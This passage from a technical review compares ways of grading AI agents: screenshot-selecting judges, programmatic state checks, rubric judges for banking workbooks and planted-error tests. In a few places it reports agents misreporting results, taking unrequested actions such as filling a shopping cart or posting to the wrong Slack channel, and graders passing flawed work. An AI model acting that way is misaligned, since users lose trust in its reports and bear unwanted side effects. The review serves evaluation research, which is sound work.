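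A correlation between tool use and accuracy is weaker evidence. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a judge for mathematics problems could make a limited number of Python calls, and it used Python slightly more often when its verdict was correct. This doesn't show that more calls would have corrected the wrong verdicts, because calculations may be easier to run on easier problems.

Extra calls don't help if the record doesn't contain the evidence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, graded simulated family members on 32 criteria, such as how they respond to an insult. A judge that could search the recorded events reached a pass or fail verdict in 54% of cases, against 56% for a judge that read the record once. In many sessions nobody had insulted anyone, so the record contained no response to grade. A judge that joined the simulation as a family member and provoked the relevant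 situations reached a verdict in 92% of cases. Its agreement with human labels was 70%, against 40% for the searching judge.

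## Desktop and web tasks: selected screenshots versus the state of the application

An agent that works through a computer's screen leaves a screenshot for each step and a log of its clicks and keystrokes. The evidence that shows whether it completed the task may be in only one screenshot, or in none, because applications keep much of their data in files and databases they don't display. A model grader usually chooses a few screenshots to open, while a programmatic check reads the application's data directly. Several studies from 2026 compare one or both methods with human labels.

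### Too many screenshots for one reading

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,373 cases made from recordings of people doing desktop tasks. The median recording has 121 steps and the longest has 358. Each failed case pairs a recording with the instruction for a closely related task, so the judge sees finished, plausible work that doesn't quite match the instruction.

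To give a judge every screenshot at once, researchers in one evaluation had to shrink each one to 512 by 332 pixels. For models that accept less input, they also merged four screenshots into one image. *EVIDENT* (2026) notes that shrinking the images loses fine detail, while reading them in small batches loses the connection between distant steps. It instead has a model describe each screenshot in text, so that the judge can read the descriptions of the whole run. This worked better than giving the judge raw images, especially on longer runs, but the judge can't recover a detail that the description left out.

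Other graders leave screenshots out by a fixed rule. One judge that Sun and colleagues tested sees only the last three. *Gym-Anything* (2026) shows its grader the first three, every third one from the middle and the last three. Such rules take little computation, but they ignore what the task is. The end of a run can also be a poor guide to whether the agent succeeded. In one test by Lù and colleagues, a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing.

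When judge agents in *AgentHorizon* chose which screenshots to open, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 per run, Claude Opus 4.7 eight and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30, or about 10%, 6% and 25% of the median run length. On the 528 hardest cases, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 80.9% when it chose its screenshots and 68.6% when it received all of them at reduced size. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, did better with all of them (77.6%) than with its own choice (70.4%). The program around the model also differed between the two conditions, so the gaps can't be attributed to selection alone.

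### How OpenComputer's judge picks its evidence

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has a checklist averaging seven items. It scores agents with programmatic checks, but the researchers also built a judge agent that works through the same checklist in two stages.

In the first stage, the judge reads the agent's written reasoning and list of actions, and picks a small set of steps likely to hold evidence for each criterion. In the second, it opens the screenshots from those steps and scores each criterion. If the screenshots don't show enough to decide, it can ask for more.

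In one task, the agent must create three nested collections in Zotero, a reference manager: Papers, Vision inside Papers, and Object Detection inside Vision. A judge would look for the steps where the agent created each collection and for a screenshot that shows the nesting. The programmatic check uses Zotero's stored data to test whether Vision is a direct child of Papers.

The checks read an application's state by whichever method is most reliable. They can read spreadsheet cells through LibreOffice's programming interface, query the small databases in which many programs keep their records, or parse a saved file. The results don't depend on which window was open or how far the agent had scrolled. The checks cover every item on the checklist but miss any change that isn't on it.

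### 113 verdicts against 95

Wei and colleagues had human annotators grade 120 completed runs and compared their verdicts with those of both graders. The programmatic checks agreed with the humans on 113 runs, and the judge did so on 95. That difference is too large to be chance, even if the judge's 25 errors and the checks' seven all fell on different runs. On single checklist items, agreement with the humans was 97.3% for the checks and 92.2% for the judge.

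The gap grew from five percentage points on items to 15 on whole runs because one wrong item can change the verdict on a run. If a run had seven items and the errors were independent, the judge would get every item right in only 57% of runs. Its actual agreement was 79%, so its item errors must often have occurred together in the same runs, or in runs that failed on another item anyway. The published agreement figures don't separate false passes from false fails.

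The paper's examples show two ways a screenshot can mislead a judge. In one, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The result looks almost the same on screen, especially when the grid lines are thin or the image has been scaled down. A judge can therefore choose the right screenshot and still misread it, whereas the workbook data shows exactly which cell holds each word.

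In the other example, a terminal window holds an error message and an output file is missing. A screenshot captures only one position in a long scroll of text and can't show that a file is missing from the disk. If no screenshot shows the decisive line, the judge has to infer from the available screenshots whether the program succeeded, and choosing better among them won't help. *Screenshots Are Not State* (Abrich, 2026) lists other things a single screenshot can't show, including off-screen tabs, closed folders and changes to data that no view displays.

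Timing also affects how accurately a judge grades. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a judge with human labels on 518 intermediate checkpoints and found high agreement, with a kappa of 0.87. The false passes occurred when an action seemed to succeed but another window covered the real state. The false fails occurred when the agent briefly reached the required state and then minimised or switched the window.

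### Model verdicts had already improved the checks

Wei and colleagues had already refined the programmatic checks in the comparison by running an agent on 450 simple calibration tasks and comparing each check's result with a model's verdict on the same run. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 runs. The researchers traced the disagreement to an error in the check in 76 of these runs, and their automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76 errors.

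One of the repaired checks concerned darktable, a photo editor. An agent had imported three images, tagged them and given them star ratings. The model judge, which needed only to see the tag on the screen, found all ten criteria met, but the check failed four of them. It searched for the tags in the database file library.db, while the current version of darktable stores tag names in data.db, which the check could also access. The query ended in an error, which the program counted as a fail.

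Before these repairs, the checks agreed with the human annotators on 85.2% of the same 120 runs, or about 102, and the judge agreed with them on 95. The checks' original lead was therefore about seven runs, and the repairs added another 11. The final comparison is between code that a model helped to debug and a model working alone. Because the procedure stops when the checks and the judge agree, the repairs could have made the checks repeat the judge's mistakes. The rise in agreement with humans suggests that the repairs mostly fixed real faults. The procedure can't find errors that the checks and the judge share, because those errors produce no disagreement.

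The choice of tasks also favours checking by code. The researchers kept only tasks whose results a program could check, leaving out 17 that had at least one criterion code couldn't fully verify. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that an arrow and two boxes exist but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. A judge with a screenshot might do better on such tasks.

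Sun and colleagues tested more cleanly what application data adds by keeping the same judge agent and changing only what it could inspect. On Android phone tasks, its accuracy was 77.0% when it could inspect only the screen and 90.5% when it could also read files and databases. It passed three of 41 failed runs in each condition, so the whole gain came from recognising more of the successful runs. With the screen alone, the judge reached a decision in only 45% of cases, and the researchers counted every undecided case as a fail.

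A grader with access to an application's data also needs to know where to look. In the same study, a model wrote a checking script for each task without first inspecting the application's stored data. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, these scripts passed 16.9% of the failed runs, slightly more than the 15.4% passed by a judge that saw only the final screenshot. On OSWorld, the scripts passed 25.9% and the screenshot judge passed 27.9%. The judge agent, which inspected the application before deciding what to check, passed 7.7% of the failed runs on AndroidWorld and 13.9% on OSWorld.

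### Scoring every screenshot against every criterion

OpenComputer's judge relies on the agent's own account to decide which steps to look at. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present the Universal Verifier, a system for web tasks that avoids this. It first writes a rubric from the task description alone. A model then scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few that score highest for each one.

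One task is to find the face wash that GQ or Men's Health rates best and buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scores 10 for identifying the product and 0 for both Amazon criteria, while a later one scores 10 for progress towards the purchase. If the verifier ranked all screenshots in a single list, as the earlier system WebJudge does, evidence for one criterion could take most of the places. Ranking the screenshots separately for each criterion reserves some places for each.

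When two screenshots have the same score, the verifier chooses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. When a criterion has a highly relevant screenshot, the verifier also drops earlier ones with low scores.

The verifier then extracts evidence from each chosen screenshot and scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's actions and text alone and once with the visual evidence. A discrepancy can reveal that the agent made up a claim or copied it wrongly. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

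In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier selected ten different screenshots for closer analysis and made 65 model calls. It therefore views every screenshot briefly but analyzes only about a fifth of them in detail. It can still miss an error that is too small to notice in the first pass if the screenshot gets a low relevance score.

### Which changes raised agreement, and at what cost

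The first version of the verifier agreed with human labels barely more than chance would predict, but after 32 experiments its kappa was about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gain to better rubrics. Early rubrics included requirements that the task never stated, such as a link to an event when the user had asked only for the event and songs by its performers. They also penalised the same mistake more than once. For example, a hotel search lost marks because the agent had chosen the wrong neighbourhood in the previous step. Better screenshots would not have corrected these errors, because they were in the rubrics.

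The researchers compared the finished verifier with WebJudge and with WebVoyager's grader, which reads all the screenshots up to a limit. They also reran those two graders with GPT-5.2, the model their own system uses. The table shows how often each grader marked failed runs as successful and successful runs as failed, first on 140 runs labelled by in-house experts and then on 106 labelled by outside annotators.

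| Grader and model | False passes, 140 runs | False fails, 140 runs | False passes, 106 runs | False fails, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second. Neither of the other graders scored above 0.43 with GPT-5.2, so a stronger model doesn't explain the whole advantage. The researchers credit the way their system handles screenshots, but it also differs from the others in its rubric, two scoring passes and final check, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

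The grader almost never passes a failed run, but it also fails many successful ones, which lowers the overall score. If 60 of 100 runs are correct, a grader that passes 1% of the failures and fails 32% of the successes gives a score of 41%. Part of this strictness comes from the scoring model. With the same rubrics but GPT-5.1 instead of GPT-5.2 as the scorer, false fails fell from 28% to 14% and false passes rose from 0% to 12%.

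Both sets of labels also make the verifier look somewhat better than it is. The researchers used the 140 runs to develop it, and annotators settled on the labels for the 106 runs after reading its verdict and reasoning. Kappa between the verifier and the annotators' initial labels, given before they saw its output, was only 0.39, and the verifier failed 62% of the runs that the annotators had initially passed. Two annotators working without the verifier's output agreed more closely with each other (kappa 0.57).

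After seeing the verifier's output, annotators changed 34 of their individual verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some of these changes were corrections. For example, one task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so the annotator trusted the result until the verifier's output identified a cheaper car in the same list. But people may also defer to a confident written argument, and we can't tell from the higher agreement how often that happened.

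### When the benchmark's own verdict is wrong

Screenshots can also expose mistakes in programmatic checks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet reviewed the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots in each run. They sorted the runs into real failures, correct work that the benchmark had rejected, broken tasks and unclear cases.

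Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These were all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they agreed. The final verdicts came from the human labels for these runs and from the models' shared verdict for the other 46.

In the audit, 23 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task correctly, and in seven the task itself was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

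WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, marked correct work as wrong in five of the 23 failures audited (21.7%). Dong and colleagues attribute these errors to its answer matching. In one case, the agent correctly listed the five posts in a books forum that recommended a single book, but the benchmark marked it wrong. OSWorld marked correct work as wrong in eight of 57 cases, mostly because its checks didn't allow for another valid solution. The audit found no wrong verdicts among WorkArena's 24 failures, which the benchmark had checked against the records and fields of a business application.

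The 21.7% is a share of recorded failures, so it is not comparable with the false-fail rates in the table above, which are shares of successful runs. It also comes from only 23 cases, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 42%. Because the audit didn't include any passes, we can't tell from it whether WebArena's scores are too low overall.

The researchers then had both models judge the runs again from the text alone, without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 identified eight of the correct runs that had been rejected, down from 14 with screenshots, and Claude identified six, down from ten. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would have changed if the models had judged the runs again with the screenshots.

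The human reviewers in the audit weren't fully consistent either. On the 104 runs that both groups reviewed, one group judged 20.2% of the benchmark's verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. Sun and colleagues also found errors in OSWorld's official labels. The official check had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs that their judge agent appeared to pass by mistake.

### What a chosen sample can find, and what it overlooks

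If one screenshot out of 121 holds the decisive evidence, a random sample of 12 will include it 10% of the time. A judge that searches for specific evidence can do far better. In a phone task from Sun and colleagues, an agent had to find a nearby park. Its answer read well, but a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park. Sun and colleagues compared their judge agent with three other judges on this run. Two of the three passed it, while the judge agent found the map.

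A judge can also use one finding to decide where to look next. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, the judge starts with the final screenshot, moves to selected earlier ones if that isn't enough, and then tests the live application. This is an efficient way to settle a specific question, such as whether the agent saved a file.

The judge is worst at choosing which steps to check when it has no sign of a problem. An agent that types into the wrong cell will usually describe the action as if it had used the right one, so a judge that picks steps based on the agent's descriptions has no reason to check that one more closely. A rubric also won't direct the judge to an action that nobody expected. In one run that Rosset and colleagues describe, the user asked only for a comparison of delivery options for a car part, but the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Their verifier makes a separate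 pass to look for such side effects.

*AgentHorizon* suggests that harmful or unwanted side effects are hard to spot when the agent reaches its main goal. As a judge, GPT-5.5 identified 78% of the cases in which the agent missed the goal, but only 24% of those in which it reached the goal and also did something harmful or unwanted. A case counted as identified only if the judge rejected the run and named the type of failure, so these figures understate how many bad runs it rejected. Claude Opus 4.7, also acting as a judge, passed a run in which the agent completed a project update but posted a message to the wrong Slack channel. Checking only that the message existed would not have revealed the error.

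A judge may also stop gathering evidence too early. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that had to decide whether the video player VLC was in fullscreen mode. It failed the run because playback controls were visible, although they can also appear in fullscreen mode. It did not query the window's size, which the benchmark's own check compared with the size of the screen.

To check a requirement for an exact number, a grader needs a complete list. In another phone task from Sun and colleagues, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A judge that looked at the final screenshot passed the run, and so did a script written for the task. The judge agent found the extra clips by reading the phone's media store, where it could count every new video.

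## Investment-banking files: many criteria, one grading session

The rubric for one investment-banking task can contain more than a hundred criteria about the same spreadsheet and slides. A grader can open the files once and check every criterion, or start a new session for every few criteria and reopen the files each time. Extra sessions cost more, but the grader has fewer criteria to keep track of in each one. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, measured how much the extra sessions improve accuracy.

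The tasks come from *BankerToolBench*, an earlier benchmark that Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) created with 502 current and former investment bankers. It contains 100 assignments of the kind junior bankers receive, such as valuing a company from its forecast cash flows or preparing a slide deck for a client. Human bankers needed five hours per task on average. For their dataset, BankerVerifierBench, Dücker and colleagues drew 24 of these tasks at random and paired each with one agent's run, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. The rubrics have 67 to 128 criteria each, 2,464 in all.

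Two practising bankers independently marked every criterion as met or unmet. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria (kappa 0.82), and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements and corrected some labels. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met and 831 are unmet. The main measure is F1 for unmet criteria. False passes and false fails are counted per criterion, not per run.

### What four graders can see

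AutoRubric reads only the trajectory, not the finished files, but the trajectory records the values the agent wrote and the sections it created. Archipelago compares the file system before and after the run, extracts the content of changed documents and gives it to a model. Extraction can lose a workbook's formulas and layout. Both graders make a separate model call for each criterion.

Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files itself but follows a predetermined workflow, with steps such as locating and reading a file. Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, a judge agent that decides what to inspect for each criterion. Gandalf has a terminal and a file editor and runs in the same environment as the graded agent, so it can open a workbook in its native format, run code over it and query the same market data. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, which prevents it from changing the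 work it grades. On this dataset, it can also read the trajectory.

All four graders used Gemini 3 Flash in this comparison:

| Grader | Evidence | Wrong verdicts | Cost of grading 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Trajectory only | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Extracted content and file changes | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed workflow | 18.5% | $53.25 |
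| Gandalf | Files in their original environment, and the trajectory | 9.2% | $9.81 |

Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 and Archipelago's was 0.852, a difference that could be due to chance with only 24 tasks. Agent-as-a-Judge scored 0.702. It wrongly passed 296 of the 831 unmet criteria (36%), while Gandalf wrongly passed about 115 (14%). Access to the files did not guarantee accuracy, since a grader that never opened them made far fewer errors than Agent-as-a-Judge, which read them through a poor procedure.

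The graders differ much more in cost than in accuracy. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for every criterion. Grading a single task this way with the more expensive GPT-5.4 cost $189, at about 357,000 tokens per request, and the researchers stopped the run. Gandalf normally splits a rubric into two sessions and reuses what it has read for about fifty criteria at a time. The agents' 24 runs had cost $14.36 to produce. Grading them cost less than that with Gandalf and more than five times as much with AutoRubric.

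Grading from extracted content was much less accurate when the evidence was not in documents. The researchers repeated the comparison on a private set of 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, in which agents send messages and make bookings. Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8%, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf and 7.6% for AutoRubric. Nearly all of Archipelago's errors were false fails. It rejected about 80 of the 160 met criteria and passed only six of the 236 unmet ones. It probably counted a message as unsent when it had no evidence that the agent had sent it.

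Changing the judge's model also shifted the balance between false passes and false fails. When Gandalf graded the banking files with GPT-6.1-Sol instead of Gemini 3 Flash, its F1 changed little, from 0.864 to 0.849, but false passes fell from about 115 to 22 and false fails rose from 111 to 266. With Gemini 3 Flash, the errors nearly cancelled out, so Gandalf marked 66.4% of the criteria as met, almost exactly the true share. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it marked 56.4%. A benchmark that reports the share of criteria met would therefore show a score ten points lower after this change of model.

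### From 64 criteria per session to four

In the batch-size experiment, Dücker and colleagues kept Gandalf, its model and the agents' files the same and changed only the number of criteria in each session. They graded the whole dataset three times at each setting. The second column below shows how many sessions a rubric of median length, 104 criteria, would need.

| Criteria per session | Sessions for 104 criteria | F1 for unmet criteria | Cost of grading 24 runs |
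|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| about 51 (two equal sessions) | 2 | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 7 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 13 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Accuracy rose as sessions shrank from 64 criteria to 16, then fell slightly at four. The judge made about 236 errors at 64 criteria per session, 199 at 16 and 216 at four, assuming false passes and false fails stayed about equal in number, as they were in the main comparison. Shrinking sessions from 64 criteria to 16 avoided about 37 errors in 2,464 verdicts, at roughly 43 cents per error. The further reduction to four cost another $46 without reducing errors.

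The judge gave a verdict on every criterion at every setting, so the experiment varied how much attention each criterion could get, not the share of criteria checked. The results don't show how many sheets or cells the judge opened. A judge grading 64 criteria at once may settle many of them from one general reading of the workbook, while a judge grading 16 has more reason to return to the file for a particular cell. With fewer than 16 per session, the added sessions may mostly repeat the same reading.

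The limit on the judge's steps is unlikely to explain the results. A session could run for 500 steps, but in a related test with GPT-5.4-Mini, Gandalf made only 43 model requests per task, or about 22 per session. It could make fewer than one request for every two criteria because one script can print or test many cells. In *AJ-Bench*, a tight turn limit cut inspections short, whereas this judge usually stopped on its own. Time may have mattered more, because a session could last at most 29 minutes whether it covered six criteria or 64.

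The researchers give no confidence intervals for this experiment, but some settings were repeated or nearly repeated. Every rubric has between 67 and 128 criteria, so a maximum of 64 per session also produces two sessions, and that setting's F1 was within 0.004 of the one with two equal sessions. The default setting scored 0.862 here and 0.864 in the main comparison. Sessions of 16 criteria scored 0.880 here and 0.877 in a separate study with slightly different guidance. Repeating a setting therefore changes F1 by a few thousandths, far less than the 0.022 gained by reducing the maximum from 64 criteria per session to 16.

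However, grading the same 24 runs repeatedly doesn't show how much the result depends on those particular runs. When the researchers resampled tasks to compare pairs of graders, the 95% intervals extended 0.008 to 0.02 on either side of the measured difference. By that standard, the gain from 64 to 16 is probably real for this judge, but the fall of 0.010 from 16 to four could easily be chance. Sixteen is also the best of six settings, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it would if retested.

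RewardKit, a similar judge that grades the whole rubric in a single session, gives more reason to expect only small effects. With GPT-5.4-Mini, it scored 0.884 and cost less than Gandalf, which scored 0.883 using two sessions. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 and RewardKit 0.880. The two judges differ in other ways, but grading about a hundred criteria in one session did not seriously harm RewardKit's results with either model.

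For graders without tools, the evidence on grading many criteria in one call is mixed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared grading one criterion per call with grading the whole rubric in one call, across 27 combinations of judge and dataset. Only two differences in accuracy were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and both favored separate calls by about six points. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found small and mixed effects on research reports, but every model it tested lost accuracy on long coding transcripts once a call held four or five criteria. Those judges had to find the evidence for each criterion within one long text. Gandalf can search a file with code and return to it, which may be why it can handle much larger batches.

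A long session may also end without a verdict on every criterion. The program retries criteria that produced an error and writes no score if any still lack a verdict, according to its documentation, *Gandalf the Grader*.

### Single values and values in two places

Dücker and colleagues also sorted the criteria by what a grader must do to check them. The table shows six of their nine groups, with each grader's share of wrong verdicts:

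| What the grader must check | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single value against the task or source | 399 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Required files, sections and columns | 322 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| A figure recomputed from its inputs | 522 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Accounting signs and identities | 113 | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
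| A value traced between sheets or files | 227 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Fonts, colours and layout | 406 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

Every grader made more than twice as many errors when tracing values from one place to another as when checking single values. To check a single value, a grader finds one cell and compares it with a number, which is often given in the criterion. To check whether a figure on a slide comes from the valuation sheet, it must find both places, follow the formulas behind the cell and decide whether a small difference is only rounding. Missing any of these steps can produce the wrong verdict.

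Access to the files did not remove this difficulty. AutoRubric, which received no files, had a slightly lower error rate on these criteria than Gandalf, which could open every file. If unread evidence were the main cause, Gandalf should have had a clearly lower error rate. It seems more likely that the graders had the relevant material and failed to connect it.

Layout was just as hard. Tracing and layout together make up about a quarter of the criteria but 44% of Gandalf's errors. Some layout errors may reflect differences of opinion, because whether a slide looks professional is more subjective than whether a cell contains 7.5.

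### Extra tools and guidance made no measurable difference

Along with the files, Gandalf normally receives 15 read-only tools for looking up market data, company filings and similar sources, and a document that explains banking conventions and how to inspect the work. In a separate study with 16 criteria per session, Dücker and colleagues switched the tools and the document on and off. F1 was 0.877 with both, 0.881 with only the tools, 0.873 with only the document and 0.877 with neither.

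The tools probably added little because the judge already had the evidence. The agents' look-ups had saved market data and filings in the workspace that the judge inspected, and many criteria include the expected answer, for example that a value must lie within 5% of $102.1 billion. The judge also kept its terminal and the files in all four conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of adding sources of information but does not measure the effect of removing access to the work itself.

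With the guidance, the judge marked criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It found more of the real failures (recall rose by 0.024) but also rejected more good work (precision fell by 0.030), and the two effects cancelled out in F1. A benchmark designer who worries more about false passes than false fails might still want the guidance.

### Planting one violation per criterion

Human labels can show that a grader missed an error, but the labelers may miss errors too. A tester who plants an error knows what is wrong and where. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test a judge for MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial workbooks from scratch.

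All tasks share one list of 129 criteria, though some apply only to certain kinds of workbook. Code checks 20 of them, including whether the final answers are correct. A judge agent using GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109. It can read any range of cells in the agent's workbook, the original input file and a correct solution, and it receives a list of stored formatting properties instead of an image of the page. It has to reason from the formulas to decide whether the workbook would handle extreme inputs.

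The researchers made a pair of workbooks for each of the 109 criteria. They started from a task's correct solution and, where necessary, adjusted it until it clearly met the criterion. The task's author then edited a copy by hand to break that criterion. The violation had to be unambiguous, but subtle enough that the judge had to inspect the workbook to find it. For example, one criterion requires a single labelled date that controls every period in the model, and an author could break it by typing the dates directly into one of the sheets.

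The judge graded each of the 218 workbooks three times, and 98.2% of its 654 verdicts were correct. It wrongly failed a clean workbook in one of 327 verdicts, and it missed a planted violation in 11 of the other 327 (3.4%). The clean workbooks matter because a judge that flagged every workbook would catch every violation.

Across three runs, the published totals show nine violations that the judge missed once, one that it missed twice and none that it missed every time. A majority vote would therefore have caught 108 of the 109. The misses look like lapses of attention rather than gaps in the judge's knowledge, which would have recurred in every run.

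The test is weaker evidence about any single criterion. Even if the three runs were independent, three catches out of three would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The runs also tested only one violation, and a judge that detects a whole sheet of typed dates may miss one typed date among thousands of formulas.

### Why the planted test is easier than a full inspection

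In the planted test, the judge graded each workbook only on the criterion that the author might have broken. The criterion specified the kind of fault to look for and often the part of the file to open. A judge that has to find whatever is wrong with a workbook must first come up with possible faults, then decide which of thousands of cells to check for each. It can miss an error because it never checks for that kind.

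Two other features made the test easier. The faulty workbooks were edited copies of the correct solution, so if the judge had that solution, as it does in normal use, it could find many violations by comparing the two files. The researchers also adjusted the judge after early validation runs, for example by changing which file contents it received, and added clarifying notes to criteria it had misinterpreted. The final result therefore partly measures how well they fitted the judge to these examples.

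Knowing what to look for may matter less when the evidence is short. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test, in runs of agents that work with patients' health records. Six judges graded the faulty runs and their correct originals separately, without knowing which fault to expect. The main measure was the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of correct originals it flagged. MBABench's judge would score 96 points on this measure.

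When Ghafouri's judges saw the whole run and were asked for an overall verdict, they averaged 80 points on faults that left the agent's final answer unchanged and 69 on faults that changed it. With a safety checklist that named areas such as patient identity and medication details, the averages were 83 and 65. The checklist gave no clear benefit, perhaps because an agent had at most eight rounds per task and the judge could read everything.

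The information available to the judges made a much larger difference. Judges who saw only the final answer could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones with the same answer, yet they flagged 56% of the correct runs. On these faults, the score was 46 points when judges examined the agent's tool calls step by step, and 81 when they also saw the responses from the health records.

### The same judge on agents' own workbooks

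Poeltl and colleagues then tested their judge under normal conditions. It worked through all the relevant criteria for a workbook, about 96 on average, in a single conversation. The researchers compared its verdicts with those experts had given on the same 12 workbooks, which came from four agents of differing ability.

| Test | Verdicts | Accuracy | False fails | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
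| Planted violations, one criterion at a time | 654 | 98.2% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Agents' workbooks, all criteria together | 1,152 | 96.4% | 1.8% | 11.1% |

The share of violations the judge missed was more than three times as high on the agents' workbooks. The published rates imply that the judge missed 24 of about 216 violations. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because these workbooks met most criteria, and the judge rarely misgraded criteria that were met.

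The comparison doesn't show which difference between the tests caused the extra misses. Agents lay out their workbooks differently, so a difference from the correct solution no longer points to an error. Real violations can also be partial or debatable, while the planted ones were unambiguous. The long criteria list may also have contributed, but in BankerVerifierBench, cutting the criteria per session from 64 to 16 removed only about a sixth of the errors. If this judge behaves similarly, list length explains only a small part of the increase. Grading the same 12 workbooks one criterion at a time would test this directly.

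Many of the remaining errors may again be lapses. The researchers had the judge grade 90 other attempts three times each, and all three verdicts on a criterion matched 90.0% of the time. If a judge were 96.4% accurate and its errors were independent from run to run, all three would match 89.7% of the time. If it repeated the same mistakes, they would match more often. Grading each workbook several times and taking the majority verdict could therefore help, provided the judge is as accurate on these attempts as on the 12 that the experts graded.

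Fable 5.1, a stronger model, also found more faults when it regraded 303 attempts. It graded more strictly in 60% of the disagreements and lowered scores by an average of 1.9 points out of 100. No experts labelled these disagreements, so some of the extra faults it flagged may not be real.

MBABench's rule for passing a workbook allows for errors by the judge. At a false-fail rate of 1.8%, a perfect workbook would receive about two false flags over 109 criteria, so the rule permits a few violations at each of four levels of importance. A perfect workbook then passes about 95% of the time, but some faulty workbooks pass too. The rule permits two violations of highly important criteria, so a workbook with three should fail. If the judge has an 11% chance of missing each violation, it will miss at least one of the three about 30% of the time, and the workbook can then pass unless the judge also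 flags something by mistake. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat their pass rates, the highest of which is 16%, as upper bounds on the share of acceptable workbooks.

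## Shortened transcripts, tool results and data summaries

Often, a program shortens the evidence before any model reads it. The program may cut long tool results after a fixed number of characters, drop the middle of a conversation or replace a large file with a few statistics. The grader can't recover the removed material by taking extra turns, as it could with screenshots it hadn't opened, and it may not detect that anything is missing.

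### Grading 2,160 customer-service episodes

In tau2-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and reads and changes a company's database. A written policy sets out which changes the agent may make. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 episodes on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks and graded every episode in several ways.

The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's required actions with a reference. The model grader, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversation and the tool calls but received neither the reference nor the policy. A second version also received the policy. Im added a rule that uses no model. It fails an episode if the task called for a write (a change to the database) and none occurred, or if a write occurred when the task didn't call for one.

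The model grader received at most the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript was longer than 12,000 characters, the program kept only its beginning and end and replaced the middle with a marker. The prompt still described this as the full transcript.

The grader ran twice on each episode and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdict matched the state comparison on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the state comparison failed, and failed only 17 that the state comparison passed.

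Human labels suggest that the model grader was usually the one that was wrong. Im and a colleague independently labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 episodes, then settled their disagreements. The state comparison matched their final labels 82% of the time, the rule 77% and the model grader 58%, after weighting to represent all 2,160 episodes. By the same weighting, the agent handled the request incorrectly in about 43% of episodes, and the model grader passed roughly nine in ten of those.

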